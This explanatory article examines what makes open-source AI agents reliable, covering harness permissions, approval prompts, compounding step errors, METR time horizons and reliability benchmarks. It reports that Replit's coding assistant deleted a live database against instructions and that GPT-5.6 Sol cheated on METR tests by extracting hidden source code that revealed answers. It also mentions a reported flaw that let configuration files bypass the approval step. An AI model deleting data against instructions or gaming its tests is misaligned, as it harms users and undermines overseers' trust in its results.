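# How model quality, tool permissions and human approval determine the reliability of open-source AI agents

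## What is an open-source agent system, and what would make one reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out and reads the result until a task is finished. The model itself only produces text. In a plain chat window, a person acts on that text, but an agent can open files, write documents and send messages itself because software called a harness acts on the model's output. The harness runs the loop, gives the model its tools, enforces rules on their use and asks the user for approval where the rules require it.

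An open-source agent system is one whose harness code anyone may download, read and change. The model may also be public, or it may be a commercial service that the harness reaches over the internet. Users choose the model, the tools it may use and the actions that need a person's approval, whereas the maker of a closed product would largely make these decisions for them. Whether the agent does the work correctly, and how much damage its mistakes cause, depends heavily on these decisions.

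### One request through the loop

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to prepare a one-page brief on a customer, Hartmann Ltd, and post it to the sales team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. She has given the agent access to a folder of customer notes, her email, web search and Slack.

The harness sends the model standing instructions, the manager's request and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a short description and the details it needs (for Slack, a channel and a message). The model's first output is a tool call, which is a request to use one tool, in this case to search the notes folder for "Hartmann". The model cannot open the folder itself, and the harness determines whether the search runs.

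A permission is a rule, enforced by software and not by the model, about which tool calls may run and what they may act on. Here, the agent may read anything in the notes folder without asking, so the harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model requests the account notes, then last month's emails, then a web search for news about the company, and the same cycle repeats each time. The documentation for aisuite (2026), an open-source Python library for building agents, describes this cycle, in which the software sends the user's message, runs the tool calls that the model requests, returns the results and repeats until the conversation is complete. The library also lets developers attach a policy to the tools, which can be a list of allowed and forbidden calls, a requirement for approval, or a function they write to decide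 whether each call may run.

After five or six passes, the model has the information it needs. It sends the harness a request to save a draft, then a request to post the text to Slack. A Slack message leaves the computer and other people read it, so this time the harness stops and shows an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The manager sees the channel and the text and clicks "allow". The harness posts the message and reports success to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a closing sentence and no further tool call.

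The model chose that sequence as it worked. It decided to check the notes before the email, picked one of two files with "Hartmann" in the name, and judged when it had enough information. If it picked last year's file, every later pass relied on the wrong file, and the manager approved a tidy message with an outdated contract value. The permissions did not depend on the model's judgement. If the manager had never granted the Slack tool, the model could not have posted anything through it, whatever its output.

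### OpenWorker

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, and his collaborator Rohit Prasad announced OpenWorker on 23 July 2026. It is a free desktop agent for office work, built on aisuite. A review on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *吴恩达开源的OpenWorker，为什么「不 Work」了？* (the title asks why OpenWorker does not "work"), divides it into three layers. The top layer is a window where the user sets tasks and watches the tool calls. The second is a service on the user's computer that runs the agent loop, keeps records and handles approvals. The third consists of the models and the connectors to services such as Slack, GitHub and Outlook. OpenWorker has no model of its own, so the user either enters an API key, a code that lets software use a model company's paid service, or runs a model locally through the program Ollama. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, OpenWorker supports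 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4, and by default it asks before it saves files, runs commands or acts on outside services.

OpenWorker seems to have been called OpenCoworker at first. Ng presented a desktop agent under that name in June 2026. He, Prasad and Devika Verma had built it while extending aisuite. The two are very probably one project, though this is an inference from their similarities. They share a purpose, an underlying library and the features listed in aisuite's June documentation: folder access, connectors, scheduled automations and a free choice of models. A MarkTechPost article republished by gmagazine also reports that OpenWorker's Python code sits in a folder named "coworker". However, OpenCoworker came with a Windows installer in June, whereas Rzeczpospolita described OpenWorker in July as a macOS program with Windows support still planned.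 The Windows version may simply have lagged behind the relaunch.

In a post on 25 August 2026, Ng announced a new version of the product with built-in security agents that scan code for vulnerabilities, check a program's external packages for tampering, and inspect cloud settings for weak points. A week later, Leiphone still described the product as a public test version with acknowledged rough edges, so any detail of its behaviour in mid-2026 may change.

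Leiphone also compares OpenWorker with similar systems, and its contrast with coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code matters for reliability. Code can be partly checked by running the program and its tests, and a comparison of versions shows exactly which lines changed. A customer brief has no such test, so someone who knows the account has to read it.

### Open code and open weights

"Open" can refer to the harness, whose code is open source, or to the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. A user can run an open-source harness such as OpenWorker with a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5, or with an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek V4. Even with an open-weight model, data may leave the user's machine, because the user can rent the model from a hosting company instead of running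 it locally. The model's part of the work stays on the user's machine only if the model runs there, and even then the connectors exchange data with Slack or the mail provider.

Ng's case for openness rests on both the harness and the model. He argued in August that security teams can audit the public harness for hidden code that sends their data elsewhere, and that open-weight models can run locally, so sensitive code never has to leave the user's own machines. He also gave confidentiality as his motive in June, saying he would not use commercial desktop agents for highly confidential work because of their data-retention terms. These are good arguments about privacy and trust in the software, but they have much less to do with whether the customer brief is correct.

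Public code does give users control over the rules. A cautious company can read the code that decides whether a Slack message needs approval and change it so that every message does. Outsiders can also look for security flaws. According to Leiphone, users reported within about a week of the launch that certain configuration files could start outside programs before the user had marked the workspace as trusted, which would have bypassed the approval step. Leiphone cautions that the evidence, which consists of community reports and attempts to reproduce the fault, does not establish that every version has it or that anyone has exploited it. Users would still have found it far harder to trace such a fault to its source in a closed product.

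A person can work out what a permission rule will do by reading it, but nobody can tell from reading a parameter file whether the model will pick the right Hartmann file. Users who download the weights can run the model privately, keep the same version for as long as they like and test it at leisure, but they still have to measure how reliable its choices are.

Being able to swap models also causes problems. Leiphone collected complaints from users whose self-hosted model passed the connection check in the settings but didn't appear in a new session, and from others whose local Ollama service ran normally while OpenWorker could not load its models. When the reviewer tested an automated morning briefing, the model account had run out of credit. OpenWorker returned the same error three times without stopping or suggesting a balance check. A more capable model would not have produced the briefing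 either, because the harness can be unreliable as well as the model.

### Fixed workflows and free choice

Developers have long made undependable models give dependable results by leaving them fewer decisions. For the customer brief, a programmer could write a fixed workflow that fetches the customer's record by account number, fetches the ten latest emails, has the model summarise them under four headings, and sends the result to one named channel. The model only writes the summary. It cannot open the wrong file, because code selects the file. But if the manager asks for a comparison with a competitor, or keeps the crucial facts in a spreadsheet the programmer didn't know about, the workflow has no step for it.

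Ng said that most practical systems outside coding had, until recently, followed steps specified by developers because this made them more reliable. He said the strongest models had improved enough in the few months before June 2026 that letting the model choose each next step had become an important alternative, though "still not entirely reliable". This is a modest claim from someone launching a product of this kind, and it leaves open what "reliable" means. A user who knows that an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks still doesn't know whether to give it unsupervised access to an inbox.

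### What reliability means

The most useful definition of reliability comes from fields where failure can kill people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and process control, finds the same four concerns in each, and applies them to agents.

**Consistency** is how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a good brief on one run and a bad one on the next. Consistency also applies to the steps the agent takes and the cost of each run. An agent that reads four files on one run and forty on the next is hard to audit and budget for, even if both briefs are fine.

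**Robustness** is how well performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. For example, a web service might time out, a spreadsheet might arrive with its columns in a different order, or the manager might write "pull together something on Hartmann" instead of "prepare a customer brief".

**Predictability** is whether a user can tell in advance which results to doubt. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the briefs it rates at 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates the agent's successes from its failures. An agent that is right 80% of the time and rates every brief at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which briefs to check.

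**Bounded harm**, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, is about how much damage a failure does. A brief with a clumsy heading and a brief sent to the wrong company are both failures, but the second does more damage. One example they give is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such an instruction is only more text for the model to read, whereas a permission can block the deletion itself.

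An average success rate can hide all of this. Suppose two agents each prepare 50 briefs a month and get 40 right, a success rate of 80%. Agent A fails on the ten customers whose records are scanned images. It fails on the same ten every time the manager runs the batch, gives them low confidence ratings, and leaves their briefs unwritten. Agent B's failures follow no pattern. It reports the same confidence for every brief, and one of its ten bad briefs puts a customer's prices into a channel that a rival customer can read. The manager can write A's ten missing briefs herself and skim the other forty, but she has to check all fifty of B's against the sources, which may take as long as writing them. If she runs the batch twice, A gets the same 40 right both times, while B gets only about 32 right both times (50 × 0.8 × 0.8), assuming its failures are independent between runs. The success rate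 also doesn't show how each agent would handle a change in its inputs. If someone renamed a column in the customer spreadsheet, A might carry on as before while B dropped to 25 correct briefs.

Rabanser and colleagues treat the four properties as independent of raw ability. A highly capable agent can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range of work. In their tests, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. But reliability and ability are not fully separate, because an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 at every task is necessarily consistent. An agent that always fails is consistent too, so consistency is useful only with a decent success rate. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that users doing exploratory research may not want the same steps every time, since a new route may turn up something new.

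Their definition also leaves out deliberate attacks, such as a stranger's email containing text written to steer the agent. It covers only accidents and ordinary variation. That is a large omission for an agent with access to an inbox, and robustness in everyday use has to include resistance to such attacks.

They keep bounded harm out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look good. Harm is also worth treating separately because the harness can limit it from outside the model. Consistency and predictability come mostly from the model, and users of an open-source agent system can do little about them except choose another model. An agent with read-only access to a folder can't change its files, even if the model is bad. Requiring approval for Slack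 messages can also prevent harm, but only if the person approving a message notices what is wrong with it.

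## Why do small error rates per step add up over a long task?

The Hartmann brief took the agent about six passes through the loop. A report comparing Hartmann with three competitors might take twenty or more, and each pass is another chance to open the wrong file or misread a figure. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can therefore still fail often at the whole task.

### The simplest calculation

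Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs errors. The task succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is p^n. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete a twenty-step task about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

| Steps done correctly | 5-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
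| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Solving for n gives ln(s)/ln(p), the length of task that an agent can finish with a chosen success rate s, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 98% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps and an 80% chance of finishing one of 11. At 99%, those lengths double to about 69 and 22. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that a gain of one percentage point, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, can double the length of task an agent can handle.

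### Catching and correcting errors

Agents notice some of their mistakes. If a search for "Hartman" returns nothing, the model usually tries another spelling. Let q be the error rate per step and d the fraction of errors that the model, a program or a person catches and corrects. The remaining error rate is (1 − d)q. If q is 2% and d is 0.6, the error rate drops to 0.8%, and the twenty-step task now succeeds about 85% of the time (0.992^20).

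This way of counting repairs is generous because it assumes that the checker never changes a step that was right and that each correction comes in time. If the agent notices the outdated contract value after posting the brief to Slack, the sales team may already have used that value. The formula also probably overstates the benefit of a second check. Two independent checks that each caught 60% of errors would leave 16% of them and raise the success rate to about 94%. But a model that misread an ambiguous email the first time may well misread it again on review, so the second check is likely to miss many of the same errors.

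Steps are also not independent, which can make p^n too pessimistic. Suppose half of the manager's customers have tidy records and half have messy ones. The agent gets every step right on the tidy records and 96% of steps right on the messy ones. It still averages 98% of steps right, but it completes 72% of its twenty-step tasks instead of 67%, because all its errors occur in the messy half.

### When one mistake leads to another

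The calculation also assumes that the agent is as likely to get step 15 right as step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest of the open-weight models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per step. Its accuracy was close to 100% at the start, so it must have fallen along the way.

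Models tend to do worse as a conversation gets longer, and that alone could have explained the drop. To test this, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at that turn. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. One plausible cause is that language models are trained largely to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

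Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, largely avoided the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled the space they had for the conversation. Hiding older turns helped models without thinking, but only because the latest total contained everything they needed. It wouldn't suit an agent writing a customer brief, which still needs the account notes it read ten passes ago.

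The result for thinking models is encouraging, but it comes from one model family doing simple addition and covers only one of the ways a mistake can carry over. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even when the total it started from was wrong. A model could therefore add correctly for 85 turns after one mistake and still report a wrong sum. Similarly, an agent that picked last year's Hartmann file would produce a flawed customer brief even if it did every later step correctly.

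To study more realistic tasks, the researchers examined failed runs that others had already annotated. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the failures by hand and counted agents that simply kept repeating an action that had not worked.

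### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer, using more substantial work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses their average time on a task as its length. METR runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve of success against length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate. Both horizons measure how long the work takes a person, and the agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

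A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. An office that can tolerate one failure in five should therefore plan around 4 hours, and one that needs 99% reliability would have to plan around much shorter tasks.

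These measurements are also less precise than they look on the chart. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated on its standard harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs.

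METR published newer results in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on work in the same update that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

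Most office work is messier than METR's main tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that software can check. Naam argues that the horizons are much shorter on real work. Using data from inside AI companies, he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each project, and an expert who knows the project might work up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this, but he calculates that benchmark-based projections are 33 to 41 times the company figures, so a tenfold difference would explain only part of the gap. His exact ratios depend on several adjustments, but they are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 4-hour horizon can take over a colleague's work for a whole morning.

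A large batch of work can be many short tasks rather than one long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Fifty customer briefs are fifty short tasks, as long as the agent starts each one afresh and a mistake about one customer can't affect the next.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the logic of p^n to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model fitted the data fairly well, which suggested to Ord that longer tasks contain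 more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds at about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant rate predicts 25%. On tasks half as long as the horizon, it succeeds at 63%, while a constant rate predicts 71%.

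METR's curve relates success to the length of whole tasks and doesn't show when errors happen during a run, so the falling rate is not evidence that agents become more careful as they go. Some long tasks may suit the model well, as the tidy customer records did in the earlier example, and those would keep its success rate up at long durations.

OpenAI's own estimates for agents in use during 2026 also show success falling as tasks get longer, but by less than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. If tasks in the second group are typically twice as long, a constant failure rate would predict about 21% for them. The equivalent figures for March were 23% and 13%, against a prediction of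 about 5%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs very high reliability. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a constant failure rate, it should reach 99% success on tasks of about 14 minutes. With k at 0.6, those tasks shrink to about 50 seconds. Ord adds that METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The data don't yet show which is right, so an agent's 50% horizon isn't a sound basis for inferring its 99% horizon.

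### Several runs of the same task

Researchers use two measures of an agent's performance over repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Agents A and B from the earlier comparison each got 80% of their briefs right. If B's failures are independent between runs, its pass@5 is above 0.99 (1 − 0.2^5), but its pass^5 is only 0.33 (0.8^5). A fails on the same customers every time, so it scores 0.80 on both measures.

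Real agents lie between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Over METR's usual six runs, that corresponds to a pass@6 of about 0.67 and a pass^6 of about 0.33. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, the scores would have been 0.98 and 0.02.

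Rerunning a task can therefore help with only some failures. If an agent sometimes succeeds, comparing two runs may reveal a disagreement that someone can investigate, but if it always fails, both runs may contain the same mistake. Even choosing the most common answer from several runs brought only marginal gains in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

A high pass@k is useful when good results are easy to recognise, as with code that has tests. It is much less useful for customer briefs, which someone has to check by hand. For work that runs unattended, pass^k is the better guide. If an agent prepares a briefing every weekday and gets each one right 80% of the time, only about one week in three will have no bad briefings. To raise that to 19 weeks in 20, the agent would have to get about 99% of its briefings right.

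## How much does reliability depend on the underlying model?

Giving an agent a better model is the obvious way to make its daily briefing more dependable. Researchers measure how much this helps by changing the model while keeping the tasks and the harness (the software around the model) the same. They can also run one model in several harnesses to measure how much the harness contributes to the agent's performance.

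### Fifteen models, one harness per benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on the four properties of reliability described earlier. They ran the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, with one harness for each benchmark. The 165 GAIA questions they used require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes or refunds them under the airline's rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

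Their protocol was to run every task five times under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Runs can differ even then, because busy servers group requests differently and tiny rounding differences can change which word the model chooses.

To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning but added the abbreviations, typos and missing words of hurried typing. In other runs, they renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools' output, or made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate limits. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

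The fault test makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode the agent receives an error on only about 2% of its calls. The software around each tool automatically retries a failed call up to three times, and these retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). This may be one reason most models scored close to the maximum.

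### The consistency formula

If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula is equivalent to 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result and 0.25 is its maximum, reached when half the runs succeed.

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three only 0.04. An agent with an 80% success rate scores low because the user still has little idea whether the next run will succeed.

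An earlier preprint of the study used a faulty consistency formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Consistency scores quoted from that preprint are therefore too low. Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula in the version they published at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

Even the corrected score can mislead, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1. The formula considers only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that gave five different wrong contract values for Hartmann in five runs would count as perfectly consistent. A small number of runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because an odd number of runs can't split evenly and the results sometimes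 agree by luck.

### What newer models do better

The study's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores for each agent. The table lists seven of the models in order of release. Its figures come from the dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, *Provider* page for Google, and τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Each cell gives the GAIA score first and the τ-bench score second.

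| Model | Tasks correct | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% / 20.5% | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% / 71.8% | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% / 60.3% | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.57 |
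| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% / 82.1% | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% / 79.5% | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% / 80.8% | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.52 |

Small differences on τ-bench mean little. The dashboard's figures appear to come from three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate matches 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.5 had the same result on every run for 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 for 20, so their consistency scores differ by only one task.

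The dashboard shows that reliability lagged behind accuracy over 24 months. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate the gap, however. The overall score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness had almost no room to rise because even Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.92 on it.

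Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's *Agent* page lists its overall score as 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent has few sensible options in a customer service system with a fixed set of tools, but can go almost anywhere on the web to answer an open question. Preparing a customer brief from notes, emails and web searches is more like GAIA, so the GAIA results are probably the better guide for office research.

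**Consistency** has improved little. GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. A score of 0.60 means that it had mixed results on at least four tasks in ten. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, turning one GPT-5.5 run into another run of the same task would mean adding, removing or replacing nearly half the steps on average. Its resource consistency score of 0.61 means that its cost and effort typically varied by about half their average.

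Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as consistent as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on GAIA and more consistent on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Very weak models can be consistent because they nearly always fail, which is why Claude 3 Haiku has the same outcome consistency on GAIA as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

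**Calibration** has improved, though sometimes only because the model is right more often. The calibration score is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. If an agent reported 100% confidence on every task, the gap would equal its failure rate and its calibration score would equal its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this on both benchmarks. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.5's confidence matches its actual success on GAIA, where its calibration score was 0.88 even though only 63% of its answers were correct.

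**Discrimination** shows no such steady gain. It measures how often an agent gives a successful task higher confidence than a failed one, across all such pairs. Random ratings would score about 0.5. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence ratings are worse at showing which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had clearly better discrimination than GPT-5.2.

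Rule violations became much rarer. On τ-bench, the judge found them in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs and 6% of GPT-5.5's. The remaining violations were only slightly milder. Their average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, where 0.5 is a medium violation and 1 a serious one, though GPT-5.5's average seems to rest on only five runs. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

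Models still differ in their **sensitivity to wording**. When the researchers rephrased the questions in GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy, while GPT-5.5 kept 91%. Rephrasing reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an agent that reads an open question slightly differently can start a different search, and each later step builds on that search.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

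Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability, as agents A and B did in the earlier example. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate reliability tests would be redundant for a model that got everything right, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded on about 80% of runs, but their discrimination scores were 0.72 and 0.52. A manager who checked the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence would probably find a good share of GPT-5.5's failures. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, she might do little better than if she picked cases at random. The comparison covers only about 15 failures per model, but even with more data, she couldn't tell from accuracy alone which results to check.

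The study's two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and GPT-4o's judgements about broken rules can be wrong. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Each benchmark used only one harness, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that another might give quite different results. They tested no open-weight models, so their findings don't show how consistent or well calibrated a local model will be.

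### Open-weight models in OpenClaw

Several 2026 benchmarks compare open-weight and closed models using OpenClaw, another open-source agent system that works with many models. They mostly measure how much of the work an agent gets right, and give less evidence of whether it would succeed again on the same work.

*ClawArena* (2026) tests agents on work in which the available information changes as they go. It has 12 scenarios with 337 rounds in total, and its main comparison keeps OpenClaw fixed while the model varies. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 68.3. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 63.8, slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 and well ahead of the remaining closed models, which scored between 54 and 59. Scores varied more among the open-weight models, the lowest being 38.8 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The 25-point gap between the best and worst open-weight models was much larger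 than the 4.5-point gap between the best open and closed models, so whether a model is open is a poor guide to its score on this benchmark.

*RealClawBench* (2026) reports less favorable results for Gemma. It tested 14 models under the same protocol on 281 tasks, selected to resemble the mix in more than 76,000 real OpenClaw sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 65.8%. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, trailed the top models by more than 20 percentage points.

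Gemma's results probably differ between the two benchmarks because they test different skills. Part of the ClawArena score comes from multiple-choice questions, where Gemma got 81%, the best result of any model. RealClawBench instead requires the agent to carry out a developer's request through a series of tool calls. An office user should give more weight to tests in which the agent must produce the finished work, although RealClawBench's developer tasks also differ from customer briefs.

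Price is the main argument for the smaller models. A full run of RealClawBench cost $46.54 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.35 with Gemma 4 31B. But a gap of 20 percentage points on 281 tasks means about 56 more failures, so the smaller model saves about 80 cents per extra failure. If a person needs even a few minutes to find and repair a failed task, the cheaper model costs more overall. A higher price doesn't guarantee better results, since GPT-5.5 cost $61.87 and ranked below Claude Opus 4.7.

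A user who needs to keep data on their own machine may accept these failures, since renting a stronger model would mean sending the data elsewhere. They could still choose among open-weight models by testing them on the actual work, and the 25-point spread in ClawArena suggests that testing is worth the effort.

### Running the model locally

A benchmark score applies to the version of the model that the researchers ran. A user who downloads the same model may end up running a weaker version, partly because of the model's size. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, which take up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than most office computers can hold in memory. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, which reduces the total to about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

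Rounding a model's parameters can change its output, and in an agent, small changes can affect the result at many steps. A chat user may never notice a slightly different word, but a wrong field name in a tool call can stop the action from running, and a different choice of file can spoil the rest of the task. A good score for the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that the 4-bit copy will do as well.

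Malformed tool calls are a particular problem for agents. Suppose the Slack tool expects a channel and a message, but the model leaves out the channel or surrounds the request with explanatory text. The harness can't run the call as written. A good harness returns a clear error so that the model can try again, while a poor one may end the task or treat the request as an ordinary reply. The harness therefore determines whether the model's mistake adds one step or loses the whole brief.

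Long conversations can also cause trouble on a local machine because they take up memory alongside the model. Some software saves memory by limiting how much text the model receives. If it drops the oldest text, an instruction to use only this year's figures may disappear after the agent reads a few long emails. Even if the instruction remains, the model may give it less weight among thousands of words of other text. A short test won't reveal either problem, so a user should include at least one task as long as the real work.

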